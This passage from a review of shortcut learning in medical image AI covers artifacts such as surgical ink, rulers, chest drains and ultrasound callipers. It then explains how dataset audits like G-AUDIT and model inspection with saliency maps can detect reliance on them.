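In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues followed this by testing the scale bars that camera manufacturers print on their images. They digitally added bars from six manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions, again 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, and ran them through an approved network trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a bar, specificity was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, and with one of them the network flagged every benign mole. In the worst case the AUC fell to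 0.520, close to guessing. The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity. Testing with one manufacturer's bar is therefore a poor guide to how a network will handle another's, and a clinic could introduce a new artifact by changing its camera.

Coloured stickers, unlike ink, are associated with benign lesions in work cited by *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues, 2023). This link needs no medical reason. If one research project puts a sticker beside each mole and photographs only healthy volunteers, every image with a sticker in the pooled data will be labelled benign. A network that learns this rule will give a melanoma a lower score when a sticker lies next to it, which could lead to a missed cancer rather than the needless biopsies that ink causes.

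How much a network relies on such a rule instead of the lesion depends on the training data. For *MaskMedPaint*, Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024) assembled skin images in which rulers were associated with melanoma. A standard network reached 93% accuracy on test images from the same source but 15% on a second set. Accuracy that far below 50% suggests that rulers were associated with benign lesions in the second set. Hiding everything except the lesion raised accuracy on that set to only 38.5%. The researchers also used an image generator to repaint the area around the lesions, which added rulers to 39% of the benign training images and removed them from 47% of the malignant ones. This raised accuracy on the second set to 34%.

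Restricting a dataset to suspicious lesions weakens the link between surgical markings and diagnosis but may not remove it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates melanomas confined to the top layer of skin from those that have grown deeper. Its developers kept pictures with surgical markings. They considered the markings less of a problem than in a comparison with harmless moles, because every lesion in the data required removal. But they acknowledge that surgeons might outline thick melanomas more often, since these look more suspicious.

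### Letters on X-rays and callipers on ultrasound

X-ray technicians place a small metal "L" or "R" on the detector to mark the patient's left or right side. The letters differ in shape and position between departments, so they can identify where an image was taken. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) points out an "R" on the images from one scanner maker in a Spanish collection. Breast X-rays carry text that names the view. In preliminary results from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, a breast image classifier performed worse without this text.

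Ultrasound images contain much more text. During a pregnancy scan, the sonographer moves the probe until the screen shows a standard plane, a fixed cross-section of the head, abdomen or thigh bone, then freezes the picture, types a label and places callipers, small crosses that mark the ends of a measurement. Both the label and the arrangement of the crosses reveal which plane the image shows.

Mikolaj and colleagues trained a network to identify the plane shown in ultrasound images, using 2,830 images with text and callipers from a national screening programme. It was right on 97.0% of marked test images and 85.6% of unmarked ones. Some of this gap comes from how the images were selected, because sonographers mark the frames they choose for measurement and leave the rest unmarked. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, the marked head images averaged 3.76 and the unmarked ones 2.92, with similar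 differences for the abdomen and thigh bone. Removing the markings would therefore still leave differences in picture quality that reflect the sonographer's choice.

To separate the two causes, the researchers erased the markings from the training images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. With the best methods, accuracy on the unmarked images rose to 93.8%, so the markings explain most of the gap. Covering the markings with black boxes, which leaves their position visible, still raised accuracy to 91.7%. Adding unmarked images to the training set, about a quarter of the total, helped much less, giving 87.4%. But none of the erasing methods clearly improved accuracy on images from another country, where it stayed near 80%. Those images included earlier stages of pregnancy and a different mix of other planes, so the markings were probably not the main difficulty.

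Lin and colleagues extended the work to segmentation in 2024. They trained a network to outline 13 structures in 3,775 images and scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, or 100% when the outlines coincide. When the researchers erased the markings from the test images, the score fell by 2 to 6 points. But erasing also changes the pixels underneath, so part of the drop might come from that change.

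Their second test avoids this problem. In 110 screen recordings of real examinations, they compared the network's outlines on the same frozen picture before and after the sonographer added text and callipers. The anatomy in the picture is the same both times, so a network unaffected by the markings would draw the same outline.

| View | Score on marked images | Score with markings erased | Agreement before and after marking | Agreement after training on erased images |
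|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% | 98.4% |
| Abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% | 94.8% | 98.5% |
| Thigh bone | 93.8% | 91.8% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% | 82.4% | 97.0% |

The cervix showed the largest change, though it accounts for only ten of the recordings, and all of them came from one hospital. The failure would appear when the network is in use, because a program that outlines organs during the scan has to work before the sonographer has annotated the image, while most of its archived training images were saved after annotation.

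### Portable machines and the choice of patients

An image can also contain signs of how urgent the case was. Patients too ill to go to the X-ray department are imaged at the bedside with a portable machine. Kelly and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that could identify the equipment and the department, and had learned to associate portable machines with pneumonia. They also mention a hip fracture detector that benefited from the scanner model and an "urgent" mark. The association with portable machines is real, since very ill patients are more likely to have pneumonia. But it would not hold in a hospital that used portable machines for everyone during an epidemic, or for healthy patients while its main X-ray room was under repair.

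People's choices also determine which images exist. Few harmless moles are photographed, and even fewer get the biopsy that would supply a reliable label. The benign images in a skin dataset therefore show moles that looked worrying enough to remove, or come from another source, such as a survey of volunteers. In the second case, any habit specific to the survey's photographers is correlated with the benign label.

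### Chest drains

Doctors request many of the images in a chest X-ray archive after they have made the diagnosis. A pneumothorax, for example, is air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, then take more X-rays to check the tube and the lung. The radiologist's reports on these images may still mention the pneumothorax. ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, with labels that software extracted from such reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that some of the collection's positive labels belong to images taken after treatment.

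A chest drain, used to treat pneumothorax, meets both conditions for a dangerous artifact. It is common among patients with a pneumothorax and rare among others, and it is easier to see than the edge of a collapsed lung, which may be only a faint line. A network can therefore lower its loss by detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that reproduced a well-known model for ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set for the presence of a drain, and 80% had one. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but it was 0.94 for cases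 with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The share of positive outputs that were correct also differed, at 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Part of this gap may only reflect the larger number of drained cases, because this measure rises with the share of sick patients. The AUC does not depend on that share.

Patients without a drain need the diagnosis most. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues explain that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless. If a patient has a drain, a doctor already knows about the collapsed lung, so an alarm adds nothing. If a hospital used the network to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, patients with drains would move to the front of the queue, and a patient with an undiagnosed pneumothorax might wait behind them. The overall AUC of 0.87 does not reveal this danger because most of the pneumothorax cases used to calculate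 it had already been treated.

Differences in pneumothorax size might also explain the gap. Doctors can leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, so the cases without drains may include more small ones, which are harder for any reader to see. But a drain that works also shrinks the pneumothorax. Comparing different patients can't show how much of the gap comes from the tube. Erasing the tube from an image and running the network again would test this more directly, like the comparison of the same moles with and without ink.

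Later studies found similar gaps in other settings. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and tested them on three sets of images. Each set had the same number of pneumothorax cases and the same number of images with neither pneumothorax nor drain, but the share of pneumothorax patients with a drain varied. With 24,000 training images, the AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax patient had a drain, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. More training data raised the AUC both with and without drains, but the gap shrank only from 10 points with 4,000 images to 8 with 24,000. On ChestX-ray14, which was not used for training, the AUC was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, a gap almost twice as large. The gap also depends on the model. Pedersen and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for a newer model trained on images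 and text.

A model's reliance on drains can also be mistaken for sex bias, because men and women in these collections do not have drains equally often. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant performance difference between male and female patients in CheXpert with the natural distribution of drains, but no significant difference after balancing the two groups by drains. It concludes that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the sex gap reported in earlier studies. A developer who saw only the sex gap might collect more images of the disadvantaged group, which would leave the shortcut in place if the new images had the same pattern of drains.

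### Why metadata seldom records these habits

An X-ray machine can automatically add its model name and exposure settings to the metadata stored with an image, but it can't record that a surgeon drew on the skin or that someone later cropped the picture. Staff would have to enter these details by hand, and they have little reason to, because a drain or ink is obvious to any colleague who looks at the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists also often leave findings they consider unimportant out of their reports, and labels extracted from the reports then omit them too. The 14 labels of ChestX-ray14 cover diseases and other abnormal findings in the chest, but not drains. Any fixed list of labels can also become outdated when a new treatment leaves a new kind of trace.

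These gaps limit stratified evaluation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) criticises stratified evaluation for depending entirely on tabular data and missing image properties that no clinical log contains. Researchers who wanted to study drains had to create the records first. For CheXpert, two data science students with no experience of medical images learned what drains look like, labelled X-rays independently and discussed their disagreements until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains.

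Mikolaj and colleagues could automate the search for text and callipers because these were always yellow in their training images. They had to write an exception for the scanner's model name, which was also yellow and appeared in the black area beside the picture. A search by colour would not find a change in cropping, a different projection or a sonographer's preference for clear frames.

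## The case for auditing the dataset before training

Artifacts such as colour casts, crops, ink and chest drains are in the images before anyone trains a model on them, so some researchers favour auditing the dataset first. One audit can serve every model later trained on the same images, whereas a test of one model may not apply to the next. Auditing early also lets developers leave out a source, collect more images or choose another dataset before they have a finished model to defend or retrain.

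### Labels in the file header

Some audits take very little work. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) describes one that the researchers ran while preparing to compare quantum and classical machine learning on breast X-rays for the company Qanary. They checked whether they could predict the label from information that should have nothing to do with cancer. Their simplest test used each image's width, height, megapixel count and aspect ratio, which a program can get from the file header, the technical data at the start of a file, without decoding the image. Another test used four measures of sharpness and contrast, calculated after resizing all images to the same dimensions.

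The researchers gave these numbers to an ordinary classifier with default settings. They also adopted a rule that if such a classifier predicts the label with an AUC above 0.60, work on the dataset stops until someone has found out why. The table shows their main results for five public datasets.

| Dataset | Information used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, public copy | Image dimensions | 0.979 |
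| KAU-BCMD, public copy | Sharpness and contrast after resizing | 0.847 |
| CMMD, all images | Which part of the collection | 0.775 |
| CMMD, first part only | Image dimensions | 0.500 |
| CMMD, first part only | Sharpness and contrast after resizing | 0.581 |
| CMMD, first part only | Patient's serial number | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM | Image dimensions | 0.654 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | Image dimensions | 0.573 |
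| INbreast | Image dimensions | 0.486 |

The labels in KAU-BCMD, a Saudi collection, are radiologists' grades of how suspicious each image looks. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one, and in the company's copy of the data, dimensions alone gave an AUC of 1.00. Resizing the images removed this difference but left differences in sharpness and contrast. Toufah and colleagues expect that, without the audit, their quantum and classical models would all have scored close to 1.0. Repeating the experiment on this dataset would have produced the same result, which would have had no bearing on cancer.

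CMMD, a Chinese collection, shows how an audit can miss a possible source of artifacts. Its two parts contain different shares of malignant cases, so the researchers kept only the first, which then passed the tests of dimensions and texture. They later found that the serial number in the patient's identifier predicted malignancy almost perfectly. A network never sees this number, but the result means that benign and malignant patients entered the collection in largely separate batches, so any change of scanner or software between the batches would correlate with the diagnosis. The four texture measures did not reveal such a change, but a network might still detect one.

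The failure of CBIS-DDSM is less certain. Toufah and colleagues decided to judge the dataset by its average over 20 random splits only after seeing the results. On the official splits, both halves of the dataset scored below 0.60. The researchers describe the threshold as a screening rule. A dataset that passes can still contain shortcuts, and a high AUC does not measure how much a network would rely on the signal.

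### Utility in bits

G-AUDIT, the method in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, takes images, their labels and a table of recorded attributes, such as the camera or the patient's age. It scores each attribute for utility and for detectability, which measures whether a network can read the attribute from the image. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed the method and released a preprint in 2025, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in 2026.

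Utility is the mutual information between attribute and label:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the diagnosis is before anything is known about the patient. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits, where p is the share of each diagnosis. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

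In the two-clinic example, 22.5% of all images are malignant, which gives an entropy of 0.77 bits. The malignant share is 40% in clinic A and 5% in clinic B, which gives entropies of 0.97 and 0.29 bits. The clinics supply equal numbers of images, so the average is 0.63 bits, and the utility of the camera is 0.77 − 0.63 = 0.14 bits. This is the same quantity as the fall in training loss from 0.53 to 0.44 when a network learns to tell the cameras apart. The loss uses natural logarithms, so its values are 0.69 times as large.

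Raw mutual information tends to be higher for attributes with many different values. If every image has its own file name, the name determines the diagnosis within the dataset but doesn't help with a new image. G-AUDIT therefore subtracts the mutual information expected by chance and rescales the result so that 1 means a perfect match between attribute and label. A common version of this correction, which divides by the average entropy of attribute and label, gives 0.16 for the two cameras and 0 for the file names.

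The correction would also reduce the utility of the serial numbers in CMMD to nearly 0 if an auditor treated each number as a separate category, because the information lies in their order. Grouping the numbers into ranges, as G-AUDIT does with continuous attributes such as age, would restore the utility.

### Detectability and the role of the label

To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains networks to predict the attribute from the image and compares their predictions, Â, with the recorded values:

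1. It divides the dataset into several equal parts, called folds.
2. It trains a network on all folds but one and uses it to predict the attribute in the remaining fold.
3. It repeats this until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it.
4. It calculates the mutual information MI(A;Â), with the same kind of correction as for utility.

If the networks always recognise the camera in the two-clinic example, detectability is 1 bit, the full entropy of the attribute. If they are right 90% of the time for each camera, it is 0.53 bits, so detectability falls much faster than accuracy.

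Even if the two clinics had identical cameras, a network could predict the clinic by recognising melanomas, which are more common at clinic A. If it predicted "clinic A" for every malignant image and "clinic B" for every benign one, MI(A;Â) would be 0.14 bits, although the images held no trace of the camera. G-AUDIT therefore conditions on the label by training one set of networks on malignant images only and another on benign images only. The images used to train each set all have the same diagnosis, so recognising the disease no longer helps to identify the clinic.

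Training a separate network for each diagnosis does not fully solve the problem if the auditor then pools the predictions, as the preprint describes. If the clinics used identical cameras, a network trained on the malignant images would always predict "clinic A", because 400 of the 450 come from there, and a network trained on the benign images would always predict "clinic B". Pooling these predictions again gives 0.14 bits of mutual information. Calculating the mutual information within each diagnosis and then averaging would give 0. The error from pooling cannot exceed the attribute's utility, so it hardly affects an attribute with low utility and high detectability.

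Conditioning on the label does harm when the contents of the data determine the label instead of the other way round. In the preprint's hypothetical example, injuries and disease are unrelated, but both can kill hospital patients. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had the disease, so selecting by outcome creates a link that is absent among patients in general. In such cases G-AUDIT trains a single set of networks on all the data. For a task about stigmatising language in patient records, where the direction was unclear, the researchers did the calculation both ways and found only small differences.

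### The audit of ISIC 2019

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesions, after excluding images with missing attributes. They reduced the diagnoses to malignant and benign, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and used ResNet-18 networks to predict the attributes. The preprint reports these scores:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
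|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, image height and image width score highest on both measures. None of them can cause cancer, but each can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The networks could still infer an image's original height and width after resizing, which is consistent with the results from breast X-rays. Age has about two thirds of the year's utility but is hard to infer from a picture of a mole. Skin colour is easier to infer but has no utility in this dataset.

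An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour, the attributes that bias studies usually examine, would therefore have missed the most likely shortcuts. But high utility and detectability do not prove a flaw, because a real sign of disease would also score high on both. The researchers leave it to medical experts to tell shortcuts from signs of disease. Similarly, Toufah and colleagues report how well age predicts the label but never reject a dataset because of it.

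Excluding images with missing attributes may hide a problem. If one clinic never records skin colour, for example, the exclusion removes all its images and any artifact specific to them. Missing values can also be informative. In a G-AUDIT analysis of intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were the absence of a measurement, such as temperature.

### A worst case for the AUC

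A utility of 0.05 looks negligible, and the preprint warns that such scores have no fixed threshold and are hard to compare between datasets. Its authors therefore offer an optional calibration that translates utility into a possible loss of AUC:

1. They add an artificial mark to the training images, such as a watermark in a fixed position, which a network can detect every time. At first the mark matches the label exactly.
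2. They reverse the mark in a random share of the images, which lowers its utility, and train a diagnostic network at each level.
3. They test each network on images where the mark has the same relation to the label as in training, and again on images where it always indicates the wrong diagnosis.
4. The difference between the two AUCs is the worst-case drop for that level of utility.

The drop was about 0.2 at the utilities that year, height and width have in ISIC 2019. A weak correlation is enough to cause it. If half the images were malignant, a mark with a utility of 0.05 bits would match the diagnosis in only 63% of images. The photoacoustic experiments by Bender and colleagues also suggest that correlations of this size matter, because they already saw bias at a phi of 0.25, which works out to a utility of 0.046 bits.

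The figure of 0.2 is still a pessimistic estimate, because it assumes that a network detects the attribute perfectly and that every image in the new hospital carries the misleading value. In most hospitals the correlation would weaken or disappear, so the loss would be smaller. The researchers call the bound approximate.

The audit also scores one attribute at a time, so it can miss attributes that matter only in combination. Suppose two clinics each photograph the same number of moles, and half the moles at each are malignant. One clinic puts a ruler beside every malignant mole and no benign ones, and the other does the reverse. Neither the clinic nor the ruler has any utility alone, but together they determine the diagnosis. An auditor could also score pairs of attributes, but 20 attributes form 190 pairs.

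Measuring detectability takes most of the work in an audit, since calculating utility requires no images. The preprint argues that developers who want to train for another diagnosis on the same images can reuse the attribute predictions and need only recalculate the scores. Reuse saves less work when the method conditions on the label, because a new label requires new groups and new networks, but auditing every diagnostic model separately would still take more. Developers can also audit a test set to check whether its images contain the same correlations and would therefore conceal a shortcut.

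### Keeping the records that an audit needs

Many public datasets include too little information about patients for a thorough audit. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the main public fetal ultrasound datasets included demographic information. It also cites a survey of US brain MRI studies from 2010 to 2020, in which 77% reported the patients' sex but only 10% reported their race. Privacy limits what hospitals can publish, because detailed records may allow someone to identify a patient even without a name.

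Documentation standards aim to improve this. *Datasheets for datasets* is a widely used template in which dataset creators describe how and why they collected their data. Bridge2AI, a US programme that builds medical datasets for machine learning, also covers technical details. According to *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025), its teams record the magnet strength and pulse timing of MRI scans and the light source of eye photographs, and check that the values are consistent and biologically plausible. *VIDS* (2026), another proposed standard, scores datasets on 22 items. An item gets full credit only if a program can read it, and half credit if the information exists in another form, such as a description in an accompanying paper. The distinction matters for G-AUDIT, which needs a value for every image. But a complete record does not reveal a shortcut on its own. Every KAU-BCMD file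 included the image dimensions, and someone still had to test whether they predicted the label.

Knowledge about a dataset also grows after its release. CheXpert's creators published it without a datasheet. Some of them later helped write one, but the dataset's page does not link to it. Other teams have since added labels for chest drains or reported errors in similar collections, usually in separate papers that a new user may never find.

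Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose collecting such findings in a living review, a survey that its contributors keep updating. It combines a main paper, a separate document for each dataset and a searchable database. The first version links 16 datasets of skin lesions and chest X-rays to 24 later contributions, such as new labels, evidence of shortcuts and datasets derived from the originals. The team also wants to classify shortcuts by origin, so that a researcher working on skin images can find a related problem in eye photographs. Contributions to the review could supply new attributes for an audit. For example, once someone has labelled the chest drains in a collection, G-AUDIT can score them. However, the review depends on volunteers, and nobody is yet responsible for checking the accuracy of what they add.

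### Automated quality control

Software can create some of the missing records from the images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, a free program developed and tested on 21,862 chest X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. The program standardises brightness, finds and erases text, crops borders, corrects rotation, and flags images for exclusion or for a radiologist to review. It then produces a report comparing its findings with the metadata.

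This comparison is useful because the metadata are often wrong or incomplete. The field that should describe an X-ray series named the projection (the direction in which the beam passed through the body, such as front to back or from the side) in only 56.5% of images. In 2.9% of those, relying on the field would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* attributes such errors to manual data entry and describes networks that recognise the body part, projection and orientation from the image instead. An auditor who trusted the recorded projection would underestimate its utility and detectability, because random errors weaken correlations.

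AutoQC removed all text from 88.5% of the test images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. It removed only part of the text from 2.3% and failed completely on 0.4%. In about 0.5%, it also misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lungs. Selby and colleagues tested the benefit of removing text by training networks to recognise frontal X-rays. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when they erased the text from the test images, whereas networks trained on images without text did well on test images with or without it.

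The program was much less reliable at finding poor images, flagging only 34% of those that experts considered poor. This was mainly because it didn't detect scratches and missing pixels, which were common in one of the test collections. When the researchers excluded images with these faults, it flagged all the remaining poor ones. Radiologists and data scientists had chosen what the program should look for, partly from published reports of shortcuts, so it can miss an unfamiliar kind of artifact even though it examines every pixel.

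### Checklists for surgical video

Auditing can also begin before anyone records an image. For surgical video, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 common mistakes and 124 recommendations, based on several rounds of questionnaires with 92 experts. One mistake is to overlook misleading correlations in the data, for example when a network identifies an instrument from the colour of the surgeon's gloves.

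The experts advise developers to ask clinicians which recorded variables could not plausibly cause the outcome but might still occur alongside it, and then make sure these variables vary within every class. In the two-clinic example, the developers would collect enough benign and malignant images with both cameras to reduce the camera's utility to 0. They also recommend checking the finished dataset for links between metadata and labels, as G-AUDIT does.

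Records made for a dataset audit remain useful after training. Reinke and colleagues reanalysed seven programs that outline surgical instruments, using a dataset with notes on smoke, blood, motion and other conditions in each frame. The programs' overall scores looked stable, but the typical Dice score was 0.34 lower in frames where instruments crossed.

Few developers appear to follow this advice. Of 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading conference in 2023, 59% did not fully report the size of their datasets and 89% did not address fairness or bias. A simpler review of 89 papers from the 2025 conference found no general improvement. Reinke and colleagues do not intend the list to be exhaustive, and a developer could follow all of it and still miss a variable nobody had thought of.

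### Attributes that nobody recorded

An audit can score only the attributes in its table. The ISIC audit had no column for ink, rulers or stickers, so it could not flag them. Likewise, G-AUDIT could not have assessed the chest drains in ChestX-ray14 until someone had labelled them. The preprint's claim that G-AUDIT would automatically detect shortcuts such as these drains, which researchers originally found by hand, is therefore too optimistic.

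*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* suggests that recorded attributes can stand in for unrecorded ones. ISIC 2019 did not name the camera, but image height and width still pointed to a possible problem. In CMMD, serial numbers revealed a problem in how the collection was put together before anyone knew its cause. Such substitutes work best for differences between hospitals, devices or periods, which tend to change many properties of a file at once. They work poorly when one doctor lays a ruler beside suspicious moles but photographs all patients with the same camera, because the files may then not differ in any recorded attribute.

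## The case for inspecting the model with saliency maps and probes

An image may contain a ruler that the dataset's metadata doesn't record. A model that relies on the ruler has to compute something from its pixels, so inspecting the trained model can reveal artifacts that an audit of the metadata would miss.

An audit can also flag too many possible artifacts. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* describes networks trained on 17,587 X-rays to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case. The networks could predict all 20 from the image, and recognised the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. An audit would flag every one of these variables that correlates with fractures, but it could not show which of them a given fracture detector uses.

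Two models can also use different signals from the same images. Achara and colleagues trained two standard networks on the same chest X-rays, and one appeared to rely on signals spread across the image while the other also used more local ones. And a model may hold information it does not use, as the balanced photoacoustic networks of Bender and colleagues suggest. Finding out which signals a model uses therefore requires inspecting the trained model, and a hospital that buys a finished model often has nothing else to examine.

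*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites a study that used interpretability methods and found that some networks detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of the disease.

### Computing a saliency map

A saliency map attributes part of the model's output to each pixel. The simplest kind, the input gradient, measures how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A program can compute the gradients for all pixels in a single backward pass through the network, using calculations similar to those that adjust the network's parameters during training. Neighbouring pixels often have very different gradients, which makes the map grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients.

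Plain gradients and SmoothGrad can both miss a decisive pixel. For example, suppose an X-ray has only two pixels, a metal marker of brightness m and a piece of bone of brightness n, each between 0 and 1. The model's output is 2m + n, capped at 1. If m is 1 and n is 0.5, the sum is 2.5 and the output is 1. Slightly changing either pixel leaves the sum far above the cap, so both gradients are 0. SmoothGrad also gives 0 unless the noise is very strong. The last step of a real network has a similar but gentler effect, because it squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1.

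Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up the gradients on the way from an empty image to the real one. The credit of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(z + t(x − z)) dt,

where x is the real image, z is the empty one (usually black), and gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to pixel i. In the example, the sum grows as 2.5t and reaches the cap at t = 0.4. Until then the gradient is 2 for the marker and 1 for the bone, and afterwards both are 0. The marker gets 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the bone gets 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. These credits add up to 1, the difference in output between the black image and the real one.

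If the empty image is black, xᵢ − zᵢ is 0 for every black pixel, so black pixels never get credit. A model could recognise a hospital by the black border around its X-rays, and the border would still be blank on the map.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each responding to a particular pattern. ResNet-50, another standard network, has 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Grad-CAM averages the output's gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can show heat near a small letter but not the letter's shape. *SAM-X*, a program that sorts X-rays by body part, lays the Grad-CAM map over the X-ray in colour and averages it over five trained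 networks.

### Side markers on bone X-rays

A study led by Paul Yi of the University of Maryland shows how useful heatmaps can be. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, the team used 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders to train networks to tell normal images from abnormal ones. One version of the data included the letters that mark the patient's side or identify the technician, a second covered those letters with black boxes, and a third contained only the letters.

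A radiologist inspected 500 heatmaps for each kind of network. With the original images, 89% of the heatmaps emphasised the letters. With the letters covered, 91% emphasised bones and other anatomy, and the AUC rose from 0.844 to 0.857. The network that received only the letters had an AUC of 0.638, so the letters contained information about the diagnosis.

The AUCs also show that the letters mattered less than the heatmaps suggested. A network that relied mainly on the letters would have an AUC close to 0.638, so the network with an AUC of 0.844 must have got most of its ability from the anatomy. The share of heatmaps that emphasise an artifact is therefore a poor measure of how much the model depends on it. The gain from covering the letters was statistically significant but small, and it might change if the training were repeated.

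The maps also didn't reveal what the network had learned from the letters. In Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021), the team acknowledges that it could not determine which aspect of the letters was responsible, though it could be the technician's initials, the letters' style or their position. The team could still fix the problem because it could cover the letters completely.

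Even when a heatmap highlights the right organ, the rest of the image is worth checking. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* presents an X-ray of a very large heart, which the network correctly identified as enlarged. Most of the heat was on the heart, but the side marker and the word "PORTABLE" also had high values. The post concludes that the network had probably learned that portable X-rays more often show an enlarged heart.

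### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Inspecting hundreds of heatmaps takes time, and an odd one is easy to dismiss as an exception. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, which sorts the maps first:

1. A program computes a heatmap for every image of one class and shrinks the maps to the same small size.
2. It measures how similar the maps are and links each one to those most like it.
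3. It divides the maps into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups.
4. A person looks at some examples from each group and judges whether the model's reasons make sense.

The best-known result concerned everyday photographs. An older type of classifier, not a neural network, recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The researchers needed these edits to confirm that the heatmaps were right.

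Sorting heatmaps into groups can reveal that a model relies on an artifact in only some of the images, and nobody has to name the artifact in advance. A person still has to recognise that a group is odd, which is hard if the artifact is unfamiliar. Grouping also works best for artifacts that appear in the same place in each image. A ruler may lie on any side of a mole, so heatmaps that highlight rulers could end up in several groups unless the comparison allows for shifts in position.

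### Explanations built into the model

All these methods try to explain a network after it has been trained. *Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to compute a map before it can make a diagnosis. For each disease, one part of the model calculates what to add to the X-ray to make the disease disappear. A second network, trained alongside it, learns to distinguish the altered images from real X-rays without the disease, which pushes the alterations to be realistic. The changes needed are large if the patient has the disease and small otherwise. A simple formula then turns a coarse version of this map of changes into the probability of disease.

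The model also learns an average map for each disease during training, so a developer can inspect one map per disease instead of hundreds. To test this approach, Sun and colleagues added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the average map for that disease, and 74.7% of the text's pixels were among the 10% with the highest values. It also appeared faintly in the map for fluid in the lungs, although the researchers had not tied it to that diagnosis. They suggest this happened because the two conditions often occur together.

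They then retrained the model with a penalty for using anything outside the centre of the image. The text disappeared from the average map, and the share of its pixels among the highest values fell to 0.2%. This is good evidence that the model stopped using the text, but not proof. The part that draws the map still receives the whole X-ray, so it could detect the text at the edge and draw larger changes on the heart. Removing the text from some test images and comparing the outputs would check for this.

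On CheXpert, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, with an AUC of 0.873 compared with 0.875 for ResNet-50. A version trained with rough outlines of the diseased regions scored 0.848. But the planted text was easy to detect with an average map because it was always the same. Sun and colleagues expect the method to suit chest X-rays, where organs have similar positions in every patient, but they have not yet tested it on images with more variable structure, such as tissue slides.

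### Signals without a place of their own

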